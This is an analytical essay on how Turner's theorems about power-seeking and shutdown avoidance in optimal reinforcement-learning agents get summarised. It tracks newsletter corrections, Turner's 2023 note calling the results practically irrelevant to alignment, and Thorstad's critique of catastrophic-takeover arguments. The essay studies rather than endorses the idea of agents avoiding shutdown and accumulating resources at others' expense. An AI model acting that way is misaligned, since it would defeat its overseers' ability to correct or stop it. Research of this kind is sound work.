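Some readers tried to defend the withdrawn claim. One proposed that an agent seeks the states with the most power at the limit of its farsightedness. Turner replied that γ measures how much an agent cares about later rewards, not how many steps ahead it can plan. He agreed that gaining power is a good heuristic for an agent that can plan only a few steps ahead. However, the theorems are about optimal policies, not limited planning.

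### A missing condition in a newsletter

Shah, who summarized alignment research for the Alignment Newsletter, wrote in his draft summary of the orbit results that the required symmetries arise when one action leads to "more options" than another. He correctly explained the copy condition, in which one part of the state space matches a piece of the other, and excluded cases where either action keeps the agent in place.

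Ofer objected that this exception was too narrow, because a cycle of two states causes the same problem. Shah first replied that no suitable matching existed in that case, but after thinking again he found his own counterexample, the world with Z, S, A and B. He changed the summary to say that the two actions lead to disjoint parts of the state space, and Ofer said that he no longer saw any counterexamples. Another correction replaced a discount rate "near 1" with one equal to 1, which can change the answer, as the trade-school example showed.

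Shah was a co-author of the 2021 paper and had helped to catch Turner's mistake, so the condition is evidently easy to leave out. Proposition 6.9 includes it only indirectly, through its restrictions on policies and on other actions, and a summary that mentions only the matching omits both restrictions.

Even the amended wording omits the condition on other actions, which matters in cases like the eight-state world with a shortcut to R1.

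### The quotation marks around "options"

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, said in a quick summary of the same results that for any distribution over reward functions, if more "options" are available after action 1 than after action 2, most of the distribution's orbit has optimal policies that take action 1.

Ofer denied that the theorems show this, whatever "options" means. Applying them requires a swap of states with certain properties, and comparing sizes cannot replace that swap. He meant his example with an odd probability of death to show that the difference matters in practice. He added that the summary omits the disjointness requirement, which makes the claim false regardless of what the theorems prove.

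A defender of the summary answered that the scare quotes were there to show that "options" had a technical meaning, and that the text was presented as a quick summary with a pointer to the paper for details. The defender called the objection unhelpfully pedantic and said that the paper and other posts explained the complications. Ofer asked where, since he could find nothing in them about irregular probabilities in stochastic environments.

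The defence has some merit. "More options" can be defined to mean that one set contains a copy of the other and has something left over. The summary then doesn't involve a count, and Ofer's first objection is much weaker. But this definition doesn't rank every pair of actions. For example, three two-state loops can't be compared with two terminal states, because neither set contains a copy of the other. Readers will probably assume that "more" refers to a comparison of numbers.

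Taking "options" to mean recurrent state distributions, as Ofer did, doesn't resolve the objection about disjointness. With the unlocked Cellar, going down has more options even in this sense, but it is less likely to be optimal under uniform rewards for γ just below 1. Readers can infer from the quotation marks that the word is technical, but not how the two sets must be related.

Turner kept that condition when he summarized the result on the podcast AXRP in 2021. He described a fork in the road between two disjoint sets of outcomes and said that, roughly speaking, agents tend to choose the set with more outcomes. He immediately warned that "outcomes" and "options" have precise meanings in the paper, and later called the requirement for results at every discount rate a "pretty delicate graphical requirement". He also gave an example of what can go wrong without disjointness. In it, you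 can teleport to every place on earth except one, and you can spend an extra step on an upgrade that adds the last place. The upgrade increases your power, but for most destinations it only delays you.

The host, Daniel Filan, asked what would happen if every game of Pac-Man ended on the same "game over" screen. Turner answered that agents maximising average reward would then have no particular tendency to stay alive. Every course of action would have the same long-run average reward. Filan thought this made such agents a poor model of what to expect from smart agents, and Turner agreed that one should look instead at agents with a high discount rate below 1.

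### Correct theorems with doubtful relevance

On 16 May 2023 Turner added a note to the original post. He called the post beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims and "practically irrelevant to alignment". He expected it to harm readers' intuitions about alignment research, and said he would add the warning to related posts.

Turner's reason was that the post gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. In the theorems, a reward function is a goal that the agent pursues perfectly, but in training, reward is a signal that changes what the agent learns, and the trained agent may pursue something else. He recommended his later work with Tadepalli as more realistic.

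Another researcher had made a related criticism years earlier, arguing that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and that a table of optimal actions is a list of answers rather than a skill. Turner defended the simplification by comparing it to the physicist's spherical cow, a crude model to which one can add realistic details later. Turner has since written that the critic was right and that not listening was a serious error. He still thinks the theorems have interesting implications for goals that an agent represents internally and uses for planning.

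This correction changes which distribution matters, but not the theorems themselves. If the theorems apply to an agent's internal goals, making a prediction requires knowing which goals training tends to produce, and a distribution over the reward functions that designers might write down doesn't provide that information.

A reader of the rewritten post raised a different concern about how much the wording adds. The reader argued that the same theorems could have been presented as good news, because an agent that keeps its options open avoids irreversible changes, and suspected that people would then have felt reassured. One reply pointed out that in a branching tree most goals favour the branch with the most endpoints, but every policy eventually uses up its options and stops at one endpoint. Keeping options open at one choice therefore doesn't imply avoiding irreversible changes in general.

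### Thorstad's critique

Thorstad examines whether the theorems support the argument that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. That argument depends on a claim he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue certain aims so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The 2021 paper contains the conjecture that, for γ near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. Thorstad objects that the paper gives no extended argument for this conjecture, and that a tendency to avoid shutdown wouldn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

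He also argues that the definition of power is too broad for this purpose, because an agent that regards shutdown as best could seek power in the paper's sense by shutting itself down. This is true when the distribution used to calculate POWER contains only that agent's goal. For example, if the goal gives shutdown reward 1 and everything else 0, the shutdown state has POWER 1. But it isn't true when POWER is averaged over IID rewards, because a terminal state then has the lowest possible POWER.

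Two of his arguments bear directly on counting. One modifies the eight-state world by replacing the Dead end with Dreamland, a network of harmless states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of what the agent can do in either room, so most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad presents this as a dilemma:

- If agents really would enter Dreamland, designers could make them safe by offering it.
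- If agents would treat all of Dreamland's states as much the same, then the number of states doesn't predict behaviour, and the fact that shutdown is a single state doesn't either.

Thorstad doesn't calculate the size of the effect, but it can be calculated. Under uniform IID rewards with γ near 1, the Dead end is optimal with probability 0.24, and a Dreamland of ten states is optimal with probability 0.76 if the agent can stay in each state. If those ten states always share one reward, Dreamland's probability falls to 0.24. The dilemma is therefore an example of options that share a reward. It shows that the number of states alone doesn't determine the probability, but the theorems still hold in Dreamland.

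Thorstad's other argument is that permutations don't affect motivation. His 2026 paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* considers an agent in the eight-state world. The agent assigns 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of two states, 1 to each of two others and 0 to the rest, and it shuts itself down. For average reward, shutdown is the only best choice in 321 of the 1,680 members of the orbit (a count that isn't in the paper), but the agent acts on its own values, not permuted ones.

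One can instead take the theorems to mean that designers could easily have produced one of the other variants. Thorstad replies that this reading needs an argument about designers. He gives the example of someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Under most permutations of the correct moral values, helping her is not the best option, but that is no reason to expect a moderately decent person to harm her.

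He also doubts that a system capable of disempowering humanity would have the simple cognitive structure of the model's reinforcement learner, or as little moral understanding. These objections apply less to the theorems than to their use in forecasting.

Turner doesn't seem to have published a reply. He had already conceded in a 2023 note that the original results have little practical relevance, although for different reasons. In a separate online discussion, one commenter observed that the theorems show what happens when agents are selected from an ensemble, not that a given agent will probably seek power. Another accepted this for Turner's work but thought that Krakovna and Kramar's results came closer to describing individual agents, because they take training into account. Those results still assume that goals are drawn at random, so they answer only part of the objection.

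### A recent paraphrase

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critical paper, describes the results more accurately than most short summaries because it states the copy condition and the condition on other actions. Its glosses are looser. It labels the theorem about POWER "States with more options have more power", then says that such states tend to be optimal because they have more power. Turner withdrew that reading. The result about optimal actions doesn't depend on the result about POWER, and both come from the same pairing argument.

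Two technical details have also changed. The paper's wording is "at least as many" permutations, but its formula uses a strict inequality. The strict inequality would make the theorem false, because a constant reward function gives no votes to either side. According to a footnote, the reverse statement fails whenever the smaller set doesn't contain a copy of the larger one. The vase in the one-step room is a counterexample, because the extra option is dominated.

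The paper also describes the underlying point as a tendency to avoid states that lead only to themselves. If every path ends in such a state, no agent can avoid them all. Corollary 6.14 only compares one of them with everything else. These problems affect Tarsney's 2025 paper less because its criterion is whether one set of lotteries includes the other.

The table pairs loose sentences of the kinds discussed here with more accurate ones.

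| Loose sentence | More accurate sentence |
|---|---|
| Agents seek the states with the most power. | An action can lead to more POWER and still be optimal less often. |
| An action's chance of being optimal is proportional to its power. | With separate terminal states, IID rewards and γ near 1, it is the action's share of those states. |
| The action with more options is usually optimal. | If two separate sets of loops are the only ones, and one contains a copy of the other, average reward tends to favour it. |
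| Most goals favour keeping options open. | Under the theorems' conditions, at least as many variants of each goal favour the larger set as the smaller. |
| Optimal agents avoid shutdown. | If they can stay elsewhere, average-optimal agents tend to be at least as likely to end up elsewhere. |
| The theorems show that trained AI systems will seek power. | The 2021 theorems describe optimal policies, and training may produce other behaviour. |
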